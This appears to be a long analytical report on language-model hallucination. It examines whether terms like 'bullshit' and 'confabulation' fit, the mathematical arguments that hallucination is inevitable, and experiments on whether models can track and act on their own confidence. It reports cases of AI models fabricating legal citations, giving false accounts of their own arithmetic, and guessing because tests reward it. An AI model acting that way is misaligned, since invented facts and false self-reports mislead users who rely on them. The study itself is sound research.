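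In October 2023, Fisher gave ChatGPT a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it produced a detailed story with photographers and a soaked but smiling Major. In November, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying that there was no documented incident of this kind and that Fisher might be misremembering. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. But developers could also have produced this change by training the model to be suspicious of odd questions about politicians, so two conversations cannot establish that it was assessing the claim.

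Pantsar and Fabry object mainly to the argument that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires a real intention to mislead. Describing a program as if it had intentions doesn't give it any. The developers' intentions are a different matter, and they see no evidence that OpenAI's staff set out to deceive users about what ChatGPT does. They also object that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda. This objection seems weaker, because the definition of soft bullshit only requires the absence of an intention.

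According to Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan object that many people who prefer "bullshit" reject "hallucination" for treating a machine like a person, even though "bullshit" does the same. Gunkel and Coghlan accept human metaphors for machines, but they think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are more apt than "bullshit".

In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) propose that chatbots play the "language game of bullshit", and they use statistical analysis of text to investigate this. Statistics may well reveal a resemblance in style, but on Frankfurt's account a sincere speaker and one indifferent to the truth can produce the same sentence, so evidence of indifference has to come from how the model produces its text.

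Even if models do bullshit, their indifference to the truth doesn't establish the diagnosis that they lack the ability to tell what they know. Fisher describes a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true. If someone offered him £1,000 to say whether he knew, he could probably give the right answer, so he has the ability to tell what he knows but isn't using it.

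Frankfurt's point that bullshit can be true raises a further problem for the critic. If a model is indifferent to truth whenever it writes, it is indifferent even when it correctly names the capital of France, so its wrong answers are no better evidence of indifference than its right ones. The argument then starts from the claim that the model's way of writing takes no account of truth, rather than from hallucination. That claim is more plausible for a model that has only been pretrained than for one that developers have since trained to prefer accurate answers, because the later training makes truth affect what the model writes, however imperfectly.

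### Whether any human word fits

Pantsar and Fabry reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They start from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's 1980 theory that a metaphor helps people understand one thing by matching its parts to those of something more familiar. According to Pantsar and Fabry, a metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because there is no workable way to match them up, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself obscure. "Life is hell" has the last problem, since many people understand life better than hell.

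Pantsar and Fabry think the term "hallucination" fails in three ways. Researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are. Hallucinating also requires conscious perception, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots have any. Finally, hallucinations are errors of perception, while writing an answer is language production, which cognitive scientists usually treat as a kind of action.

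"Confabulation" has no agreed definition either. Narrowing it to false memories would not make it fit chatbots, because in the philosophy of memory that means seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and chatbots have no personal past. Pantsar and Fabry add that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their experiences, and they see no reason to attribute that purpose to a chatbot. They prefer to call the outputs "factually incorrect" or just "wrong". They don't discuss "guess", but a similar objection applies if guessing requires conscious doubt.

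This is a demanding standard for a metaphor. Pantsar and Fabry accept that a metaphor need not match in every part, so "confabulation" might still be useful for describing one feature, filling a gap without noticing it. Osler is inclined to accept several metaphors at once because each brings out something different. But Pantsar and Fabry rightly warn that a word chosen for one feature can also suggest others. A writer may choose "confabulation" because the model fills gaps, and the reader may conclude that the model's self-monitoring has failed, although nobody has tested that.

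Their critique weakens the disqualification argument, since critics can no longer reason that models bullshit, that bullshitters ignore the truth, and that models therefore cannot tell what they know. It also weakens the parity argument, which says that confident errors cannot disqualify a machine because people make them too and still count as generally intelligent. Defenders can no longer put models on a par with people just because both confabulate.

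I think the critique weakens the parity argument more than the disqualification argument. The disqualification argument can be repaired fairly easily, because its diagnosis can be stated without psychological vocabulary. Researchers can give a model a thousand questions, allow it to decline, and see whether it declines the ones it would have got wrong. Defenders of the parity argument can compare how often people and models make confident errors on the same questions. But a person and a model might both be confidently wrong 10% of the time, the person despite good self-monitoring and the model because it has none. Equal error rates would not then show that the model meets the requirement.

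### Three test cases

Osler describes the court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York attorney used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief containing citations and quotations that did not exist. "Mistake" fits this only in the weak sense in which a road map can be mistaken, because the citations were not slightly inaccurate references to real cases. The word better fits an episode in April 2025, when Anthropic's law firm used the company's model Claude to format citations and Claude introduced errors into them.

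The invented cases resemble Alexander's spoof essay, where the chance of being right is tiny and the details are there to make the answer look complete. They would count as guesses if the model had low confidence in them and would have left them out had the user made clear that a false citation was worse than none. If the model was as confident in them as in real cases, "confabulation" would be the better word. They would be "bullshit" in Fisher's sense if the model never assessed whether the cases existed. We cannot tell from the text of the brief which of these is right, and an apology from the chatbot would not help. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots apologise because they echo the kinds of things people say.

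DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, despite being told to answer only if it knew. Someone with a firm false belief would have repeated the same date, so this doesn't look like an ordinary mistake. The variation suggests that the model had spread its probability over many dates, as a guesser would. But a guesser who could recognise her guesses and was willing to follow the instruction would have declined to answer.

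"Confabulation" explains why the model didn't decline to answer, and Gilboa and Moscovitch note that patients who confabulate sometimes contradict themselves. "Bullshit" explains it too, if the model never assessed the dates. Researchers could choose between these words and "guess" by penalizing wrong answers. If the model then declined to give Kalai's birthday but still gave the birthdays it knew, "guess" would be the right word and the diagnosis would be wrong, at least for birthdays. If it declined both or answered both, the diagnosis would look stronger. Even without looking inside the model, anyone who saw all three dates would know not to trust them, because at most one could be right.

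For the last case, suppose a model correctly adds 36 and 59. One process in the network estimates that the total is a little over 90, and another works out that the last digit is 5. When a user asks how it got 95, the model falsely writes that it added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens.

"Guess" would fit only if the model had little confidence in its account of how it did the addition. "Mistake" would fit if the model had a stable but false representation of its own arithmetic. The account might also be bullshit in Fisher's sense, if nothing checked it against what had happened in the network. But the closest match is the confabulation of Gazzaniga's patients, who gave sensible explanations for actions whose real causes they had no access to. The model was trained on many descriptions of how people add, and it produces one that suits the result.

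"Confabulation" best describes a model's false account of its own arithmetic, but this case gives the diagnosis little support. A general intelligence is required to tell which of its answers to trust, but not to explain how it reached them. Most people can't say how they recognise a friend's face, yet they are right to be sure who it is. Likewise, a model that gives a false account of its arithmetic could be more confident in its correct sums than in its wrong ones.

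## Why training produces confident errors and what the inevitability proofs show

The permanence premise concerns what training and retrieval can change, so it depends on why models make confident errors. False statements in the training text are one cause, but Kalai and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining tends to produce errors even when all of that text is true. Other researchers have argued that no language model can ever stop hallucinating. Their results rest on different assumptions, and "inevitable" means something different in each.

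### From judging statements to writing them

A language model can avoid writing anything false by answering "I don't know" to every question, or by only reciting sentences from error-free training text. Neither model would achieve the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of a whole body of text, including sentences the model has not seen. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask what happens to a model that achieves this goal well.

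"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with the simpler task of judging whether a plausible statement is true. Half the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. A pretrained model can sort them because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, the rule is to accept a statement when its probability is above 1/|E| and reject it otherwise.

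The judging error is the share of the pile that this rule sorts wrongly. The writing error is the share of the model's own statements that are false. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the two are related by this bound:

writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from its training text. It is the difference between the share of the model's writing that scores above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

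The bound follows from the two ways of misjudging a statement. The |E| falsehoods share half of the pile equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model accepts a falsehood only if its probability of writing that falsehood is above 1/|E|. Each falsehood it accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error.

The model can also reject true statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the pile. If δ is small, about 30% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. True statements can fill only a little of that 30%, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are few of them compared with the falsehoods, so the rest must be false.

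A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The ratio of valid to wrong responses, |V|/|E|, is therefore about 0.5%. If the model misjudges 10% of a set of birthday statements, at least 19.5% minus δ of the birthday statements it writes will be false.

The proof assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible statements. It doesn't assume a particular type of network or that the model writes one word at a time. The bound is useful only when falsehoods greatly outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities.

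Critics can't use this bound to establish the diagnosis, because it shows only that poor judging guarantees false statements, not the reverse. If the judging error were zero, the right-hand side would be zero or negative, so the model could still write any number of falsehoods. The judge in the proof is also just a cut-off applied to the model's probabilities, so a model that fails this test might have a better signal of which statements are true.

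### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn a person's birthday only from text that states it.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. Alan Turing used the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. By that estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can do no better than guess among 365 dates for these people, so it will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

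The full theorem subtracts some corrections from that figure. Let *N* be the number of training examples, *s* the number of facts seen exactly once divided by *N*, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With at least 99% probability,

error ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a million examples, the third term is almost 12 percentage points, so the floor falls from 20% to just under 8%, even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the floor is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model with δ equal to zero can reduce its error to about *s*, so nobody could prove a much higher floor.

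The theorem assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, and that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text. A user who asks only about Einstein's birthday will see an error rate far below 20%, while one who asks about obscure relatives may see a rate well above it.

Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain every hallucination. Country capitals appear so often that the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, because authors publicise their work, yet models are notorious for inventing references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their analysis, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

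A model can also make errors because it uses a poor method, even when it has the knowledge it needs. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a word it receives in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the lower bound on errors. People write those words about gaps in their own knowledge, which don't match the gaps in what the model has learned. An obituary writer knows the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will supply a date whether or not it has learned the right one.

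Despite their bound, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Their counterexample is a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't rule this out because the system declines where ordinary text would give an answer, which makes its δ large.

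Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a form of calibration, but calibration ordinarily means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that declines to give any birthday it doesn't know departs from its training text, so it is badly calibrated in their sense, though it can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary one. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is therefore no reason to think that a model with accurate confidence must state falsehoods as facts.

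### The incentive to guess

If later training can escape the bound, we need to explain why finished models still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has confidence *c* in its best answer, its expected score is *c* if it gives that answer and zero if it declines, so guessing raises the expected score whenever *c* is above zero. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit.

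A penalty for wrong answers, like the one that SimpleQA's designers suggested, changes the best strategy. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% confident then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, although the same guess would earn 0.6 without the penalty. (The September 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as two points, but the *Nature* version has three.)

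| Confidence in the answer | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

Declining to answer scores zero in both columns. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and otherwise decline.

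Kalai and colleagues also show in their *Nature* article that a test that counts only right answers can make an improvement look like a decline. They had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if its answers disagreed. The share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 44% to 14%, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer choosing by accuracy would reject the change. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, the average score would rise from 0.05 to 0.28.

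The arithmetic is certain, but it is harder to establish that test scores make hallucination persist. The scores influence which models and methods developers choose, but the feedback used in training may reward quite different behaviour. The explanation also assumes that a model has some usable measure of its own confidence, since a penalty for wrong answers can't otherwise teach it which questions to skip. The incentive to guess is therefore a good explanation if hallucination is a calibration problem, but it doesn't show that hallucination is a calibration problem.

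Kalai and colleagues point out that recognising a gap in one's knowledge can be easier than filling it. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, whereas one with a little knowledge has to determine which of its answers are reliable. This makes it more plausible that training could teach a model to decline, though the task is difficult for a model with partial knowledge.

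### A truth built to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no amount of training will eliminate hallucination. They use computability theory, which studies what a program can work out given unlimited time and memory. They treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to every input, and assume that each input has exactly one correct answer, which some program could compute. In their definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one input wrong at every stage of its training. Any kind of error counts, whether or not the model sounds confident.

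Their proof constructs a set of correct answers that contradicts every model on a list. Here is a small version, with three models and three questions about the colours of hidden cards:

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Red | Blue | Red |
| Model B | Green | Green | Blue |
| Model C | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Truth | Green | Blue | Red |

Model A gives the wrong colour for the first card, Model B for the second, and Model C for the third, so each model is wrong at least once. The same method works for an endless list of models and questions, with each stage of a model's training listed as a separate model.

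A small change gives each model infinitely many errors. The true answer to question 1 must differ from A's answer, the true answer to question 2 from A's and B's, and the true answer to question 3 from all three models' answers. A longer list of models needs more than three colours, but when answers are text, there is always another possible answer. Model A is then wrong about every question, and Model B is wrong from question 2 onwards.

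Xu and colleagues prove this for any list of models that a program could generate, which covers all current language models. They also prove that for any single computable model, there is a possible set of correct answers on which it errs infinitely often.

The proof shows that a model would give wrong answers under some possible ground truth, but not that this ground truth holds in our world. Xu and colleagues argue that real models must hallucinate too, because the formal world in their proof is part of the real one. But this follows only for a model that has to solve every computable problem. For example, a program can get every sum right even though someone could invent a set of "correct" sums that contradicts its answers.

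The inevitability proofs do identify some real tasks that current models can't complete. For example, a list of every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet has 2ⁿ entries, so a model whose running time grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ can't write out the whole list once *n* is large enough. But it can truthfully say that the list is too long.

A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining only if the definition of hallucination is read leniently. In the theorems, "I don't know" counts as an error whenever it differs from the one correct answer. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that if a model answers any question outside its training data, there is some possible world in which the answer is wrong, which is also true of any answer a person gives without proof.

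Xu and colleagues also state that their theorem about single models does not apply to a model that receives information about the truth from a database or search engine. The theorem therefore cannot support the permanence premise for models that use retrieval.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

A model might make infinitely many errors and its users still hardly ever see one. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but fewer than one user in a million would encounter a failure.

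Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the earlier result by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They then prove that, whatever the truth is, including that one, a suitable training method can bring the probability of an error arbitrarily close to zero. The method needs enough training examples, with questions from the same distribution as the users' questions and only acceptable answers.

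Their proof uses rote memorisation. The program stores every question and answer from training and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, it will have seen almost every question anyone is likely to ask. That can take an absurd amount of data, since 26 letters and a space are enough to form about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters.

Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend building this program, and they expect realistic assumptions about language to greatly reduce the data needed. Their theorem shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent. It doesn't show that any real model will become reliable, because real training data contains mistakes and users ask about things that no one has written down.

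### Generalising in an open world

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects the computability argument but still thinks hallucination is unavoidable. He objects that real inputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and that a question can have several good answers. He also thinks "I don't know" should not automatically count as wrong.

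Bowen Xu's own argument begins with the open-world assumption, under which an intelligent system must handle an unlimited range of tasks and a future that may differ from its past. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue until the day it is slaughtered. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than another without some assumption about the cases it will be applied to.

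He divides hallucinations into two types. In false memorisation, the model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct this because the data is finite. In false generalisation, the model extends a pattern to a new case and gets it wrong. More data can fix that case, but new ones will remain, so he considers this type inevitable. Training a second model to detect errors doesn't remove the problem, because the detector also has to judge cases that weren't in its training data.

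Declining every unfamiliar question would be a poor solution, because the system would then answer only what it had memorised, like a database. A system that is told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if that problem was not in its training data.

However, a system can also answer a new question while expressing uncertainty, rather than answering confidently or refusing. The turkey could expect breakfast while acknowledging that it doesn't know what farmers do in December. A false prediction marked as uncertain isn't a hallucination in the sense that matters here. The open-world argument can be extended to cover confidence too, since a system learns how confident to be from past cases, and that confidence may be misplaced in new ones. Some confident errors would then remain, but the argument gives no estimate of how many.

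### Limited memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, find that hallucination can occur even in a closed world, where training covers every true fact and anything else counts as false. The facts are random, like a list of which 13-digit numbers belong to real books, so the model cannot work them out from a pattern. It only has to judge whether each claim is on the list. It may reject any claim, and its only handicap is limited memory.

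They prove how much memory a given quality of judgment requires when facts are very rare among plausible claims. Let P(x) be the share of facts to which the model gives confidence x, and Q(x) the share of non-facts that get the same confidence. The minimum is

bits per fact = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the scores for facts differ from the scores for non-facts. It is zero when the two sets of scores are the same, because the model needs no memory to treat everything alike.

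Guo and Li show how a model that runs out of memory can most efficiently minimize a standard training penalty for misplaced confidence. It gives every fact the same high confidence and most non-facts zero, but it gives a fraction *q* of non-facts the same confidence as the facts. It does not become vague or forget some facts. The formula then reduces to log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts one in 1,024 non-facts, and no confidence threshold can filter them out without rejecting all the facts too.

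Abstention still helps if the model's design allows for it from the start. According to Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a system with the same 10 bits per fact could accept as few as about one in four million non-facts if it could reject half the true facts. Users would then get many unnecessary refusals. Accepting no non-facts at all would require unlimited memory or rejecting everything.

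That last result holds only as the number of plausible claims grows without limit. Memorizing a finite set perfectly can take little storage. For example, an exact list of 10,000 numbers chosen from all 13-digit numbers takes about 31 bits per number, or 39 kilobytes in total. A modern model has far more storage than that, but Guo and Li argue that training devotes much of it to grammar, reasoning and other patterns that help with many predictions.

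Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The networks gave some strings not on the list the same high confidence as those on it. Guo and Li then trained an existing language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 real or made-up book numbers. The memory implied by its scores was within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. The adjustable part of the model stored less than 0.3 bits per connection, compared with about two in the small networks, so a model's size is a poor guide to how much of a particular list it can store.

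These results are a poor guide to how often users will encounter a hallucination. The fraction *q* is a share of all plausible falsehoods, and someone who asks only about real books will never see any of the false book numbers. Guo and Li also note that retrieval avoids the memory limit by storing facts outside the model, and that further training on a list can make the model devote more memory to that list.

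### Whether the proofs apply to people

The computability argument applies to people as easily as to models. Someone could write down every answer a person would ever give and imagine a world in which infinitely many of them are false. If a computer could in principle simulate human thought, the theorem of Xu and colleagues applies directly to people. A critic who denies that a computer could do this needs a separate argument about the mind, one that doesn't involve hallucination.

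Bowen Xu extends his argument to people, who also misremember things and draw false conclusions from limited experience. He regards hallucination as something to tolerate in an intelligent system, so his paper is a poor source for the claim that inevitable hallucination disqualifies language models from general intelligence.

The memory theorem of Guo and Li doesn't depend on neural networks either. It would apply to a person memorising telephone numbers, provided that the brain can store only limited information about them. But a person and a model with the same limit could use their memory differently, and so make confident errors at different rates. The person might forget half the numbers and rarely accept a false one, while the model might recognise them all but accept many false ones.

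The pretraining bound is the only one of these results that doesn't also apply to people, because people don't normally try to reproduce the frequencies of everything they have read. A person asked for a stranger's birthday has no reason to supply a date just because obituaries usually contain one. Base models differ from people in this way, but the bound covers only the first stage of training, and developers can later train a model away from this behavior.

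None of this establishes the permanence premise, which concerns the ability to tell knowledge from guesswork. Xu and colleagues derive a corollary that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating, by which they mean that every such model would make errors in at least one possible world. The same is true of a typical adult, so the corollary doesn't put models below an ordinary human standard of self-knowledge.

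Guo and Li's theorem comes closest to supporting the premise because it is about telling learned facts from plausible falsehoods. It shows that a model with too little memory must confuse some of them. But each extra bit of memory per fact halves the number it confuses, so the theorem describes an ability that improves with memory rather than one that training can never supply.

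## Whether language models can tell what they know

When Anna is unsure about a quiz question, she may feel doubt, tell the examiner how sure she is, and leave the question blank. A language model could likewise have an internal signal that tracks whether it knows the answer, a stated confidence that reports the signal, and a policy that uses the signal to decide whether to answer. A model might have a good signal and still express certainty about every answer, or it might accurately report low confidence and answer anyway.

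The diagnosis is hard to maintain if models have a signal of what they know and can act on it, even if they often report it inaccurately or fail to use it.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models "lack metacognition entirely". In their account, nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones, and "I'm not sure" is just another likely phrase. They conclude that a model must predict even where a person could withhold judgment. Their argument rests on how models work, not on measurements. Since at least 2022, other researchers have been measuring whether models can tell what they know.

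### Predicting their own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models much weaker than today's. A model answered a question, then saw its answer and judged whether it was true. The probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence. Without examples to imitate, this confidence usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. When the largest model was first shown 20 examples, the answers it rated more than 50% likely to be true were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

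The model also judged short answers better when it saw several of its own attempts at the question. Asked to name the third president of the United States, it might answer James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. The disagreement is a reason to doubt any one of these answers, and the model wouldn't have that information if it saw only "James Monroe".

The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. They had a model attempt each trivia question 30 times, then trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, what share of those answers were right. The table shows how often this predictor gave a higher score to a question the model usually got right than to one it usually got wrong. Random scores would achieve 50%.

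| Tested on | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Story completion | 61% | 85% |
| Writing short programs | 69% | 88% |
| School maths problems | 62% | 75% |

These results bear on the permanence premise because they show how far a model's trained ability to predict its own success carries over to new subjects. The predictor trained only on trivia beat chance on all four new tasks, but on three of them not by much, and its scores there were badly calibrated. On story completion it gave low scores to almost everything, so a model that declined to answer whenever the score was low would have declined nearly every question. The predictor kept some of its ability to rank questions by the chance of a correct answer, but lost most of its ability to estimate that chance.

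A predictor like this might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone, rather than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was better at predicting its own success than the other's. The difference was modest, so general difficulty probably explains much of the result, but not all of it.

Training on human feedback made the models' confidence look much worse, but an adjustment called temperature scaling largely repaired it on three tests. Temperature scaling makes extreme probabilities milder without changing their order. At the study's setting of 2.5, a 99% probability on one of two options becomes about 86%, because odds of 99 to 1 shrink to 99^(1/2.5), or about 6.3 to 1. Since scaling can't reorder the answers, the useful ranking must have survived the feedback training, which had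 made the probabilities too extreme.

### A familiar name is not a known answer

Researchers can also look inside the network for signs of what a model knows. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) reports patterns of activity that show whether a model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. One pattern responds to athletes the model knows. These patterns also influence what the model writes. In an earlier version of the paper, researchers altered them and could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about unknown things that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

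Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, shows how such a signal can go wrong. When it answers users, it has a group of internal features, active by default, that promote "I can't answer". A well-known name activates other features that suppress this group. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it can't find a record of him. When researchers strengthened the features for known answers, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

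The same mechanism produced a real hallucination. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he had not written. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known answers, which suppressed the features for "I can't answer". When researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. It had also declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

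In this case the model had a signal, but it tracked whether the name was familiar, not whether the model knew a paper by that person. Familiarity is often a good guide, because a model that has read a lot about someone can usually answer basic questions about them. It misleads when a person is famous enough to seem familiar but the model has not learned their publications. The diagnosis is partly right about such cases, since telling the model to be more careful would not improve its signal.

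This account of the mechanism is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. But the example counts against the permanence premise, because the model learned to decline in later training. When the same model continues a text instead of answering a user, it writes that Michael Batkin plays pickleball.

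### From doubt to declining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their confidence when they decide to abstain. The researchers turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. For a question about who won a 2010 engineering award, the options were three people and "Golden Gate".

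OpenAI's GPT-4o first answered 1,000 questions with no option to abstain. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining and warned the model, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of questions attempted |
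|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% | 63.7% |
| Option to abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |

GPT-4o tended to decline questions on which its earlier confidence had been low. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to answer as to abstain. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text.

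In a separate step, the models rated their own answers on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the models' probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models analysed, they helped predict abstention even after controlling for the probabilities. This is hard to explain if a model's statements about its uncertainty are only likely phrases, unconnected to anything that guides its behaviour.

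To test whether the model's confidence affects how often it abstains, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions the model had answered correctly, 25 with confidence and 25 without, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two groups. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions reduced abstention to 7%, while subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

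This experiment is less decisive than it looks. The researchers measured confidence as the model's probability for its best answer minus its probability for abstaining. Adding the difference may therefore have partly just pushed the model towards answering, whether or not it knew the answer. The results fit that explanation. Gemma got 53.7% of its answers right when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% when it answered only 33.5%. Its accuracy should have risen much more if it had mainly been dropping the questions it didn't know.

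GPT-4o also chose which questions to answer less well than its confidence signal allowed. When it could abstain, its wrong answers fell by 23 percentage points, but its right answers fell by 34. If it had attempted the same number of questions but picked those on which it was most confident, about 94% of its attempts would have been right instead of 69%, assuming its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. The false warning may explain part of the gap, since it gave the model a reason to suspect questions it could have answered.

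The policy also depended on wording. In another test, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Given the same instruction, Gemma hardly ever abstained until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases written by another model, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. A person who understood the instruction would not need it phrased a particular way. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions even when allowed to, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

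### Errors that rephrasing can fix

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. Kim and colleagues separate the two cases by rephrasing the question without adding hints. They also vary the instructions and how much randomness the program uses to choose each word. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

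If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a "confabulation". The word has a broader meaning in psychology, so this report uses the plainer terms "recoverable error" and "persistent error".

The researchers tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on closed-book factual questions. The table divides the questions the models first got wrong.

| | Recoverable error | Persistent error | Expressed uncertainty |
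|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions asked only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One instruction also invited "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

A recoverable error doesn't fit the diagnosis well. The model could have produced the right answer, and comparing several of its answers would have revealed that something was wrong, as it often did when Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer twice. But a model that writes one answer and stops doesn't use this evidence.

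Some recoverable errors are probably lucky guesses, because a question counts as recoverable if the model gets it right even once. A model that picks a birth month at random has a 58% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. For the typical recoverable question, the models were right on only 13–17% of 30 rewordings, which is weak evidence that they knew the answer.

In a persistent error, the model lacks the knowledge or can't reach it, so it could not have answered correctly, but it could have recognised that it didn't know. When one of the instructions invited "I don't know", the share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, and nearly all the rest became expressions of uncertainty. This suggests that the models had some signal of doubt they had not been using, which is consistent with a calibration shortfall.

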